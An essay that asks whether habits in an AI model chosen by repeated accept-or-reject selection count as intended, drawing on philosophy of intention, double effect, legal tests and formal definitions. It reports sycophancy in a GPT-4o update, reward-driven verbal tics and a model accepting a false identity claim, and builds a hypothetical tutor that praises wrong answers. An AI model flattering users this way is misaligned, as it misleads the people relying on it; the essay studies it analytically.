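# Whether behaviour selected by repeatedly rejecting AI models counts as intended

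## How a model comes to behave in ways nobody wrote

Developers often produce an artificial intelligence (AI) model by accept-or-reject selection. They train several candidate models, test them, discard the ones that fail, and repeat until they have one they are willing to keep. The person or organisation that decides which one to keep is the selector. The model they keep often has habits that nobody wrote into it. Did the selector intend those habits?

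A model's habits might count as intended because the selector chose that model, and a different choice would have given users a model with different habits. But the selector may never have described a particular habit, wanted it or known about it. Companies already write as if this question were settled. In April 2025 OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company had first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Yet OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had done this "in ways that were not intended". Judging that description takes some knowledge of how a model gets its behaviour and an account of what intending is.

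### Training, weights and rewards

If an ordinary program prints "Well done" after a wrong answer, a programmer can find the line of code that produces the message and delete it. Models of the kind behind ChatGPT have no such line. They come from deep learning, in which, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a model learns a task from data rather than relying on hand-written instructions. The model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection between units. During training, engineers run examples through the network, and an optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output until the network performs the task. Nobody chooses the individual weights or the patterns the layers come to respond to; the procedure finds both. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*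 describes AI assistants, including the company's own Claude, as "grown" through this process, in contrast to normal software.

*Learning by Design* (Enni and Assent, 2021) distinguishes the learner, a program that a human designs and implements, from the model that the learner produces from data. Developers choose the data, the network architecture, the quantity to optimise and the search procedure. These choices govern how the weights change, and they affect behaviour only through the weights. They leave much of the model's behaviour undetermined, because many different models can fit the same examples and still respond differently to inputs that the examples did not cover.

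Enni and Assent therefore want developers to start from a written objective that states what data the model will work with, what it should do, why, and where people will use it. They regard the objective as a declaration of the developers' intent and compare recording such design choices to preregistering an experiment. In this report, a "brief" is a statement, made before selection begins, of what the model is supposed to do. Most of what a finished model does will not appear in its brief.

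A language model gets its weights in two stages. In pretraining, it learns from large amounts of text to predict how a document continues. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant. Anthropic holds that human-like behaviour is already the default at this point and that developers need not instil it. OpenAI describes its post-training as two steps. Developers first train the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and an algorithm updates the weights to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The score is called the reward signal. OpenAI combines several such signals, which cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative importance of each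 signal shapes the resulting model.

Developers can use the same test as a reward and as an evaluation, since both are scores. An algorithm uses a reward to change the model's weights, while a person uses an evaluation result to decide what to do with the model, either directly or through a rule they set in advance.

### Four points of acceptance and rejection

The smallest decisions happen inside reinforcement learning, where each rated response changes the weights a little. People design the rating scheme but see very few of the individual ratings, and the scheme can favour things they never thought about. In late 2025 OpenAI noticed that its models were putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal that the company had designed to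 encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, the signal tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs to the same problem without them, though nobody had asked for creatures. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblins. During training, the habit also grew in samples without that personality, by nearly the same relative proportion.

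Developers also have a model produce many samples, keep the ones that pass some check, and use those for training. Rejection here applies to individual samples, and it affects the model only later, when training on the remaining samples adjusts the weights. Mentions of goblins spread this way too. OpenAI found many of them in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It explains the spread as a loop in which a reward makes a verbal tic more common, the tic appears in sampled outputs, and the model is trained on those outputs. As part of the fix, OpenAI used a filter at this same stage to remove training data containing creature words.

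Developers also compare whole models. GitHub Copilot suggests edits to programmers as they type, and *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how the Microsoft teams that build it choose between candidate checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's weights. The teams combine offline benchmarks, end-to-end testing, trials on themselves and controlled experiments on users, because each reveals different aspects of the system's behaviour and the benchmarks alone do not perfectly predict what happens with users. In the part of one benchmark named MustAvoid, a candidate scores by not making undesirable suggestions that the team has identified.

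The number of candidates can be much larger. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI search systems, mentions vetting up to hundreds of candidates before any reaches users. In one case, the vetting caught a candidate with a 16% drop in a quality measure on company queries. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) treats "version acceptance" as a separate stage of development and notes that the most recent checkpoint is not necessarily the preferred one.

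A selector can also keep a candidate while knowing its faults. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a small Tamil language model, reports that the model's developers fixed their selection rule in advance and then found that no checkpoint satisfied it. The checkpoints from step 700 onward failed only one item on the identity test, in which a user falsely claimed that the model had earlier called itself Gemma, a different model. The checkpoints went along with the claim. The developers waived that item and chose step 700. They report that the released model still has the fault.

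The developer then releases the model, often after an A/B test, in which different groups of users receive different versions and the developer compares the results. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 went through all these stages. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. By their account, engineers made many versions, used intelligence and safety evaluations to narrow them to a handful, and tried those on users. A version known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for the chatbot's tone, said that HH felt off. The company released it anyway, then within days replaced it with an earlier version, GG. GG was also too flattering, but it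 had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that OpenAI did not want to lose by going back further.

The two accounts of this episode do not quite agree on what people had noticed before the release. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice, although some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the Model Behavior team had set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the concern never reached the people who made the decision, or reached them only as a vague complaint about tone, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether that happened.

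A developer can also release a model to some people and not others. According to its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic evaluated several snapshots of the model during training and held a 24-hour internal review before staff could use an early version widely. It then gave the model to a small number of partners but withheld it from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

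### Discarding a model and adjusting one

Developers can base all these decisions on the same standard. The Copilot teams, for example, use one taxonomy of valid and invalid edits to filter data, set rewards and evaluate candidates. But a standard's effect depends on where developers apply it, and the difference is greatest between adjusting a model's weights and discarding the model.

When a training algorithm adjusts a model, it works out which way to move each weight, and the next response comes from a slightly different network. Rejecting a candidate model leaves the surviving candidate's weights unchanged, so whatever the survivor does afterwards, it was already disposed to do. Rejection also provides very little information. It does not identify the weights responsible for the failure, and if the test is an overall rating, it may not even identify the behaviour responsible.

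A selector who only accepts and rejects can therefore choose only among models that the training process produces. The base distribution is the range of models the process would produce if nobody rejected any, together with their probabilities. If every model in that range praises wrong answers, rejecting models will never yield one that doesn't. The selector must also accept or reject each model as a whole, so a selector who picks a model for its accuracy also gets its manners, verbal tics and mistakes, including those that nobody tested for.

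In practice the two processes mix. Enni and Assent point out that results on held-back data often guide the design of the next version. A developer who sees seven candidates fail will usually form a theory about why and change the data or the reward before training the eighth. The rejections then influence the eighth model's weights through the developer's beliefs about what went wrong. If nothing is redesigned, the selector only rejects candidates until accepting one. This is the purest form of the practice, and the one in which it is hardest to say whether the resulting behaviour was intended.

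### The tutoring example

In real cases it is uncertain who knew what, so an invented case with those facts fixed is useful. A company wants a mathematics tutor for schoolchildren. Its brief is for a model that helps pupils learn and keeps them willing to practise, and includes nothing about praise. The company trains eight candidates using slightly different training recipes, gives each to a group of pupils for a fortnight, and asks the pupils for ratings. It rejects the candidates that pupils rate poorly and keeps one.

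That model turns out to praise wrong answers. When a pupil adds a half and a third and gets two fifths, the model calls it excellent work. It corrects the mistake late and gently, if at all. No programmer wrote an instruction to praise mistakes, and nobody deliberately put examples of it in the training data or designed a reward for it.

The example has four variants, which differ only in the team's state of mind when it makes its choice. The eight candidates, the pupils' ratings and the surviving model's weights are the same in all four.

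- **SOUGHT.** The team notices the praise and keeps the model for it. Perhaps its members think that children who hear they are wrong give up.
- **USED.** The team notices the praise and dislikes it, but believes that it raises the ratings. High ratings are what the team is after, so it keeps the model.
- **TOLERATED.** The team notices the praise, dislikes it, and believes that it does nothing for the ratings. It keeps the model because the ratings are good and puts up with the rest.
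- **UNNOTICED.** Nobody on the team sees the praise. They check the ratings, find them good and keep the model.

A pupil using the tutor could not tell which of the four teams had chosen it. The teams may also be wrong about what affects the ratings. The praise could be raising the ratings in TOLERATED, where the team thinks it has no effect, but not in USED, where the team thinks it does.

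## Intending a result, foreseeing it and putting up with it

All four teams in the tutoring example kept the model, and the model praises wrong answers. A short argument runs from these facts to the conclusion that every team intended the praise:

1. The team kept the model intentionally.
2. Praising wrong answers is part of what the team kept.
3. So the team intended the model to praise wrong answers.

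Both premises hold for all four teams. Each team kept the model deliberately, and the habit was in the model's weights whether or not anyone had looked. If the argument worked, a selector would intend everything the chosen model does, including faults discovered years later. The argument fails, but a more careful version is much harder to answer.

### One act under several descriptions

The conclusion does not follow from the premises. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose 1957 book *Intention* shaped most later work on the subject, pointed out that a person can know what they are doing under one description and not under another. *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching page from God and the Good Life, reproduces her example of a man sawing a plank, who is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise. He may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it belongs to Smith.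 In that case, he performs a single act that is intentional under the description "sawing a plank" but not under "sawing Smith's plank".

The UNNOTICED team also performs a single act. It keeps the candidate with the best ratings, and in doing so it keeps a model that praises wrong answers, which it doesn't know. According to the argument, because the act is intentional under the first description, it is also intentional under the second. By the same reasoning, the man would intend to saw Smith's plank.

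The argument therefore needs another premise, that the team knew about the behaviour. This excludes UNNOTICED, whose team did not know. The other three teams did know, but knowledge may not be enough either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) adapts another of Anscombe's cases, in which a man paid to pump water into the cistern of a house finds out that the water is poisoned and carries on. According to the entry, he poisons the people in the house intentionally but neither intends nor wants to harm them. Both claims can be true if intending a result requires more than knowing that one is bringing it about.

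### What an intention does

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) treats intentions as parts of plans. People decide in advance what they will do, which lets them coordinate their actions over time and with one another. On this view, an intention differs from a wish or an expectation in how it affects the rest of a person's thinking. Someone who intends a result has to work out how to bring it about, and they cannot rationally adopt a plan they know is incompatible with it unless they give up the intention. They also try to bring the result about, track their progress, and adjust what they do.

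Bratman's example is a runner who knows that a marathon will wear down his sneakers. The runner also intends to get to the track by nine, so he thinks about how to get there, and on the way he pays attention to where the track is. He doesn't think about how to wear down his sneakers, or check during the race whether they are wearing down on schedule. Bratman concludes that the runner expects the wear but does not intend it. The runner does intend to be at the track by nine, but only as a means to running the race.

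The praise plays this part for only some of the tutoring teams. Suppose that a month after release an unrelated update stops the tutor praising mistakes. The SOUGHT team has lost the behaviour it kept the model for and must look for a way to restore it. The USED team never liked the praise, but it expects the ratings to fall and needs another way to keep them up. The TOLERATED team is pleased. It could have ordered a filter to remove the praise on the day of release without disrupting its other plans. The UNNOTICED team is unaware of the change.

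A good practical test of whether a team intends a behaviour is therefore to ask if it would count losing the behaviour as a failure. The test has to hold the team's beliefs fixed. The USED team would gladly drop the praise if someone convinced it that the ratings didn't depend on the praise, but that wouldn't show the praise was unintended, because people drop any unpleasant means once they learn they don't need it. The runner, likewise, would sleep later if the race started at noon. Formal definitions of intention are meant to make such "what if" questions exact.

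### What repeated rejection shows

A team that trains only one model, notices that it praises wrong answers and keeps it might be in SOUGHT, USED or TOLERATED. Suppose another team rejects seven candidates in a row because they correct mistakes plainly, and stops when the eighth praises wrong answers. This team checked for the result, treated its absence as a failure and tried again, which the runner never does with his sneakers.

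Trying again is a standard mark of intention in computer science as well. Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990) builds a logic for artificial agents on Bratman's account. An online summary of their theory, *Cohen and Levesque*, lists seven properties that they say any account of intention should respect. One is that agents keep track of whether their intentions succeed and tend to try again after failing. Another is that agents need not intend all the side effects they expect. A team that keeps rejecting candidates for lacking the praise shows the first of these properties. The second means that a team that does nothing to secure the praise may know about it without intending it.

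A record of rejections can mislead, however. All seven discarded candidates may have lacked the praise even though the team was tracking only ratings. The UNNOTICED team could have this record, much as breeders can change a feature of a breed without ever thinking about it. The informative case is a candidate that gets excellent ratings and corrects mistakes plainly. If a team discards that candidate and has no other complaint about it, the team is tracking the praise.

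Even real tracking does not prove intention. Bratman adds in a footnote that the runner might watch the state of his sneakers because he uses them as a pedometer, and he still would not intend to wear them down. Similarly, a tutoring team might notice that praise for wrong answers appears whenever a training step meant to make the model patient has worked. It would then discard the candidates that do not praise mistakes, because their training has evidently failed, and plan to remove the praise later, without ever intending the praise. So tracking is good evidence of intention until someone offers another explanation for it. The absence of tracking is stronger evidence against intention, provided the team had occasion to track anything. A SOUGHT team that gets what it wants from its first candidate has no such occasion, so we do not see whether it would have rejected a candidate that lacked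 the behaviour.

The long search also affects what the team can be said to intend before it has a winner. Bratman describes a player who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. The player knows that the machines are linked so that nobody can hit both. Trying for both is sensible, because it raises the chance of hitting one, but intending to hit both would be irrational. Bratman suggests that the player might intend just to hit one of the two. A company that trains eight candidates in order to release one is in a similar position. It intends to release whichever one passes, not to release each of them, and until it has a winner, it intends only the behaviour that its standard for passing covers. At that stage, the team has an intention about praise only if praise is part of that standard. It can form a new intention when it sees how the winner behaves.

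### Means and side effects

The difference between USED and TOLERATED is an old one in moral philosophy, usually illustrated with two bomber pilots. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes Bratman's description of them. Terror Bomber bombs a school to kill the children and terrorise the enemy population. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant, knowing that this will also destroy the school next to it. He has worried about the children a great deal and decided that destroying the plant is worth it. Both pilots know that the children will die, but Terror Bomber intends their deaths as a means to winning the war, while Strategic Bomber expects them as a side effect. With far less at stake, the USED team intends the praise as a means, as Terror Bomber intends the deaths, while the TOLERATED team expects it as a side effect, as Strategic Bomber does.

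Many people think it matters morally whether someone intends a bad result or only foresees it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that one may kill an attacker in self-defence if one intends to save one's own life and not to kill. In Joseph Mangan's 1949 formulation, a person may do something with both a good and a bad effect under four conditions. The act itself must be good or at least indifferent, the person must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and there must be a serious enough reason to allow the bad effect.

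So "we did not intend it" is only part of a defence. Pruss, in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, considers a manufacturer who makes a rubella vaccine knowing that a few patients will die of side effects. Under the doctrine, the manufacturer is blameless for those deaths only if the public health benefit is large enough. Michael Walzer, whom the Stanford entry cites, adds that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some risk or loss of their own to reduce that harm. The TOLERATED team would have to explain why it did not keep a slightly less popular candidate that tells children when they are wrong.

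The most awkward objection to the doctrine is that one can draw the line between means and side effect almost anywhere. Jonathan Bennett argued in his 1980 lectures that even Terror Bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead for long enough that the enemy surrenders, so he could say that he intended the appearance of death and merely foresaw the deaths. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because the harm is so close to the means that separating them seems absurd, though it is hard to say why.

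The USED team can try the same argument. It might say that it needed happy pupils, that praise makes pupils happy, and that it didn't need any of their answers to be wrong. On this account, the team intended a tutor that praises every answer, and the praise for wrong answers was a side effect of children making mistakes.

One reply is to look at how the team described the behaviour in its own reasoning. Suppose its members thought that praise after a mistake kept the ratings up, since pupils who get the answer right are content anyway. Then the wrongness of the answers was part of why they expected the model to do well, and they cannot leave it out of their intention afterwards. If they thought that praise in general kept the ratings up, their defence is accurate. In the tutoring example, the USED team by stipulation credits the praise for wrong answers, so the defence fails. On this reply,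 Terror Bomber intends to kill if he planned to kill, even though a plan that specified less would have served him just as well. In practice, few teams write down their reasons this precisely, so they can choose the more favourable description later. This makes a team's intentions hard to establish, but the team may still have had specific ones.

Warren Quinn answered the objection differently, by giving up the claim that the harm itself must be intended. His version asks instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something that harms them, in order to further a purpose through their involvement. The USED team deliberately has the tutor praise pupils who have made mistakes in order to get their ratings. That is direct involvement, whatever the team thinks about the damage to the pupils' arithmetic. In TOLERATED, the praise serves no purpose of the team's. Quinn's version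 distinguishes the two teams without any argument over thin descriptions, but it is a theory of which harms need more justification and leaves open what an agent intends. According to the Stanford entry, the literature offers no clear resolution of the closeness problem. The hardest cases are those in which the agent never distinguished the two descriptions.

### Deciding on the whole package

TOLERATED still causes trouble, because someone can now restate the opening argument with better premises:

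1. The team decided to keep the model.
2. It knew that keeping the model would mean praise for wrong answers, and it took this seriously when deciding.
3. Anyone who decides on an option, knowing and having considered one of its results, decides on that result too.
4. A rational person who decides on something intends it.
5. So the team intended the praise.

This applies the puzzle in Peet's *Contrastive Intentions* (2023) to a model. In Peet's example, a billionaire offers Ben $3,000,000 to fill a house with poisonous gas. Ben starts pumping, discovers a family inside, and reluctantly continues. Nearly everyone denies that Ben intends to kill the family. His payment depends only on the gas, he is not looking for ways to make sure they die, and he would not stop them from leaving. But premises 3 and 4 imply that he does intend to kill them.

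Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, defends the third premise with the case of a father who cannot both collect his child from school and get to a job interview. The father decides to go to the interview but, because he finds the choice painful, treats leaving the child at school as something he predicts and not as something he has decided. Rozeboom argues that the father has not really settled what to do. Believing that an option has a drawback is different from accepting the drawback, he argues, because a person who learns of a serious drawback after deciding may start to waver. Gilbert Harman, by contrast, thinks that believing in the side effects is enough, and that including them in the decision too wastes mental effort.

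The third premise looks especially strong when a team can only accept or reject a model, because the team could not have taken the ratings without the praise. A team that says it chose only the ratings sounds much like the father.

The fourth premise is weaker. In a 1987 book, Bratman accepted that people decide on whole scenarios but held that their standing policies can keep parts of a scenario out of what they intend. A team with a policy against misleading children could decide on the whole model without intending the praise. Rozeboom points out a strange consequence. A team with no scruples about praise has no policy to exclude it, so that team would intend the praise and a team with scruples would not, even if neither had any use for it.

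Rozeboom's alternative starts from the claim that to consider an option seriously, a person has to assign it an end. The tutoring team considers each candidate as a way of getting good ratings, so it has a provisional intention for each one: if it decides to keep this candidate, it will do so to get good ratings. When the team chooses a candidate, that condition is met, and the team intends to keep that candidate in order to get good ratings. Its decision also includes the drawbacks it has agreed to put up with. This account fits model selection well, and it explains why a team can acknowledge the praise as part of its decision without having intended it.

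Peet keeps both premises but changes the conclusion, holding that intentions can be comparative, like preferences. Ben intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping. He does not intend to kill them rather than let them live, since he would happily go on pumping with the house empty and would not have to change his plans to do so. In the same way, the TOLERATED team intends to release a tutor that praises wrong answers rather than one with poor ratings. It does not intend to release this tutor rather than an equally popular one that corrects mistakes, because nobody offered it that model.

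Peet grants that little depends on whether a comparison like this is called an intention, but argues that the state functions in some ways like one. Ben, for example, has to find a way to overcome his scruples if he is to go through with it. A company that knowingly releases a flawed tutor also has to plan around the flaw, perhaps by preparing an answer for parents who will complain. The developers of the Tamil model Agaram 2.5B waived a failed test item and released the model with the fault. On this view, they intended to release a faulty model rather than none, but it would be misleading to say they intended to build in the fault.

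The restated argument therefore supports at most a comparative conclusion. To show that a team intended a behaviour outright, the argument needs a different premise, that the behaviour was among the team's reasons for keeping the model. With that premise, it succeeds for SOUGHT and USED and no longer needs any principle about deciding on packages.

### Doing something intentionally without intending it

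People who hear about the TOLERATED team may still feel that it praised children's mistakes on purpose, and Bratman's theory partly allows for that reaction. Bratman thinks that if the runner's sneakers are a family heirloom and he notices as he runs that he is ruining them, he wears them down intentionally, although he still does not intend to. The TOLERATED team also notices what it is doing and minds. So one can say that it intentionally released a tutor that praises wrong answers, and still deny that it intended the praise. Bratman thinks the two words differ because "intend" describes a state of mind that should let us predict what the person will plan and pursue, while people use "intentionally" partly to say what someone is responsible for. Someone who foresaw a bad result cannot escape responsibility for it by saying they did not want it.

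Experiments have since found that blame affects people's use of "intentionally". In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories about a company chairman. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he does not care about the environment and only wants to make money, and the programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The second story is the same, including the chairman's indifference, except that the programme helps the environment. Of the people who read the first story, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read the second said he helped it intentionally.

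Researchers disagree about why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which credits Harman with noticing the pattern in 1976, treats it as a sign that moral disapproval may bias how people describe actions. If so, it is a problem for double effect, because people would be using their moral verdict to decide what counts as a side effect and then using the side effect to justify the verdict. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman (2004) argued that people avoid saying the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally because it sounds like excusing him. Edouard Machery (2008) suggested that the pattern might not depend on morality at all. In his test, a thirsty customer who wants the largest drink learns either that it now costs a dollar more or that it comes in a commemorative cup, and he does not mind either way. People were much readier to say that he paid the extra dollar intentionally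 than that he got the cup intentionally. Machery proposed that people see a cost as something one takes on in order to get a benefit.

On Machery's explanation, calling the TOLERATED team's release of a praising tutor intentional reflects the fact that the team accepted a drawback. On the other two, it may reflect little more than disapproval. None of the three shows that people think the team *intended* the praise. According to Peet, Knobe found in 2004 that although people readily say in such cases that someone brought about a side effect intentionally, most avoid saying that the person had the intention of doing so. A survey about an AI company's conduct could therefore get opposite answers depending on whether it asked if the company produced a result intentionally or if it intended that result.

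### Two legal tests

Courts have also drawn this line, though not all in the same place. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) concerned a rule for selecting civil servants, under which Massachusetts considered every qualified veteran ahead of anyone else. Feeney, who was not a veteran, passed several competitive examinations during 12 years as a state employee, and each time the state ranked her below male veterans with lower scores. Fewer than 2% of the state's veterans were women, according to Karst's *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney 442 U.S. 256 (1979)*, so the harm to women was foreseeable. The Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two. It held that discriminatory purpose means choosing a course of action at least in part "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. Foreseeable harm can be evidence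 of such a purpose but does not amount to one.

English criminal law goes further and counts some side effects as intended. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, sets out its distinction between direct intention, where the result is the person's purpose, and oblique intention, which covers these side effects. The leading case is *R v Woollin*, which the House of Lords decided in 1998. Woollin had killed his baby son by throwing him onto a hard surface. A jury in such a case may find that the defendant intended death or serious injury only if it is sure that this result was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant realised it. The standard illustration is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He has no wish to kill the passengers, but he knows that they will almost certainly die if the bomb goes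 off.

Under both tests, the USED team intended the praise. It kept the model partly because of the praise, and disliking a means is no defence. Ashton cites a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official. The UNNOTICED team did not intend the praise under either test, since the *Woollin* test depends on what the defendant actually realised, not on what a reasonable person would have realised. The tests give different results for TOLERATED. That team kept the model in spite of the praise, so under *Feeney* the praise was not its purpose. But it knew that a tutor with this habit was virtually certain to praise wrong answers once in use. If one extends the *Woollin* test from death and injury to the behaviour of software, a jury could find that the team intended the praise.

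The extension has an odd effect when a behaviour is rare and the product is popular. Suppose a tutor praises only one wrong answer in a thousand, and the company knows this. Praise for any particular mistake is very unlikely, but if pupils make 10,000 mistakes, each with the same independent chance of being praised, the probability that the tutor praises at least one is about 99.995%. Whether the company foresaw a virtual certainty then depends on whether the question is about a particular pupil or any pupil at all, and on how many copies the company sold. Under the *Feeney* test, the number of pupils makes no difference.

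## Formal tests of intention applied to a choice between models

A team intended the praise if the praise was one of its reasons for keeping the model. Definitions of intention often leave readers to judge by common sense whether something was a reason. Duff's 1990 definition, which *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes, requires that the agent wants a result, believes that an act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. It gives no method for checking whether the agent acted because of the belief.

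Logicians have tried to be more exact, but some of their systems lead straight back to the argument about packages. They often describe what an agent intends by listing the possible worlds that fit the intention. In some of these systems the following principle holds, where $I\varphi$ means that the agent intends $\varphi$ and the box means "necessarily":

$$\Box(\varphi \rightarrow \psi) \rightarrow (I\varphi \rightarrow I\psi)$$

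Under one formal principle, if keeping a model necessarily brings praise for wrong answers, every team that intends to keep the model also intends the praise. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) reports that researchers have considered this principle too strong since the early days of the field, and calls the difficulty the problem of side effects.

A different test of intention is whether the agent would still have acted the same way if the result had been guaranteed anyway. *Inference of intention and permissibility in moral decision making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) used this idea to explain people's judgements about trolley problems, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) restated it in terms of causal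 models, which are sets of variables with equations for how each depends on the others.

These researchers define intention for agents in general, with autonomous machines particularly in mind. This section applies the test to the developer, treating the team as the agent and its choice to keep one model rather than another as the act. The result does not depend on whether the model has intentions of its own.

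### Guaranteeing the result

In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis will inherit money if his cousin Rufus dies. He plants a bomb at the table where Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. Louis would have planted it even if it could not hurt Sibella, but not if it had no effect on Rufus. So he intended to kill Rufus, and Sibella's death was a side effect.

Suppose Louis wants both Sibella and Rufus dead, and either death would be worth the trouble. If Rufus were certain to die of a heart attack, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella. If Sibella were certain to die, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. Checking one death at a time would therefore imply that he intended neither. The test should instead guarantee both deaths at once, which leaves him no reason to plant the bomb. But guaranteeing both would also remove his reason in the original story, where he cared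 only about Rufus. The definition therefore needs a condition that keeps unnecessary outcomes out of the set of guaranteed outcomes.

Here $a$ is the act the agent performs and $a'$ is an alternative. The agent may be unsure of the facts and of what causes what, so it gives each possibility a probability. Its utility function assigns a number to each complete way things could turn out. $U(a)$ is the expected utility of the act, which is the average utility of what would happen in each possible case, weighted by the probability of that case. The reference set, $REF(a)$, contains the alternatives the act is compared with.

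Let $O$ be the outcomes in question, and let $O'$ be a set that contains them and possibly others. $U(a'; O'_a)$ is the expected utility of the alternative if everything in $O'$ had the value that $a$ would have given it. The agent intends to affect $O$ by doing $a$ if some $O'$ satisfies

$$U(a) \le \max_{a' \in REF(a)} U(a'; O'_a)$$

and no smaller set taken from $O'$ satisfies it. In words, once those outcomes are guaranteed, the best alternative is at least as good as what the agent did, and guaranteeing fewer of them would not be enough.

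The agent's causal beliefs affect the result because guaranteeing an outcome overrides its usual causes but leaves its effects in place. If the agent believes that praise raises ratings, for example, guaranteeing praise also raises the ratings it expects.

### The four teams in numbers

The tutoring example needs only one rival, a candidate that corrects mistakes plainly. In USED and TOLERATED, the kept model's high ratings are worth 10 to the team, the rival's ratings 4, and praise for wrong answers −2. The kept model scores 10 − 2 = 8 and the rival scores 4.

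Suppose the rival were also guaranteed to praise wrong answers. The USED team thinks that this praise produces the high ratings, so it would now expect the rival to get them too. The rival's score would rise to 10 − 2 = 8, equal to the kept model's. The team therefore intended the praise as a means, since it dislikes the praise and values only the high ratings it thinks the praise brings.

The TOLERATED team thinks that something else earns the ratings, perhaps the kept model's jokes. If the rival also praised wrong answers, it would have the same ratings as before plus a fault, and its score would fall to 4 − 2 = 2. Guaranteeing both the praise and the high ratings would raise its score to 8, but guaranteeing the ratings alone would raise it to 10. The praise is therefore unnecessary and drops out of the set, which makes it a side effect.

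In SOUGHT, both models have ratings worth 10 and praise adds 3, so the kept model scores 13 and the rival 10. If praise were guaranteed with the rival too, it would match the kept model's 13, so the team intended the praise, this time as an end.

The UNNOTICED team compares ratings of 10 with ratings of 4. Its picture of the situation does not include praise as a variable, so there is no praise outcome to guarantee. The team intended the high ratings but had no intention about praise.

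| Team | Kept model | Rival | Rival with praise guaranteed | The praise was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUGHT | 13 | 10 | 13 | intended as an end |
| USED | 8 | 4 | 8 | intended as a means |
| TOLERATED | 8 | 4 | 2 | a side effect |
| UNNOTICED | 10 | 4 | not in the team's picture | not intended |

The USED and TOLERATED teams assign the same value to every combination of ratings and praise. Given any set of candidates whose ratings and manners are already known, they would reject the same ones and keep the same one, so their records would not differ even after years of such choices. A popular candidate that corrects mistakes plainly would distinguish only the SOUGHT team, because the USED and TOLERATED teams would both prefer it to the model they kept.

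To tell the two teams apart, someone has to offer them a change whose effect on the ratings nobody has measured yet, such as a free filter that removes the praise from the kept model. The USED team expects the ratings to fall and the score to drop from 8 to 4, so it refuses. The TOLERATED team expects the score to rise to 10, so it accepts.

The calculation has to use the team's own beliefs. If praise does raise ratings, and someone puts this fact into the UNNOTICED team's calculation, guaranteed praise would take the rival from 4 to 10, level with the kept model. The team would then count as intending something it had never thought about.

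Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition gives a less welcome result when the USED team is only 90% sure that praise causes the ratings. The team's expected score for a rival with guaranteed praise is then 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4, just short of 8. Guaranteeing the ratings as well would not make the praise count as intended, because guaranteeing the ratings alone would close the gap. A small doubt therefore turns an intended means into a side effect, which is hard to accept because people rarely feel certain that their means will work.

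### Outcomes in particular circumstances

The definition so far identifies what an agent intended to affect but not which result it wanted. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who removes part of a cancer patient's lung because nothing else could save the patient, who then dies. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death. They therefore add a further definition, under which an agent intends to bring about a particular result if it intends to affect that outcome, thinks the result possible, and expects no other possible result to be better. They concede that "intends" is sometimes the wrong word, since a person who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the jackpot but does not intend to.

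Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found two faults in this addition. They imagine a recommendation algorithm that gets a reward when a user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible outcome for the algorithm but one it cannot cause. Under the 2018 definition, the algorithm intends the user to "watch" by falling asleep, but does not intend the watching that its own recommendations produce, because that is only second best.

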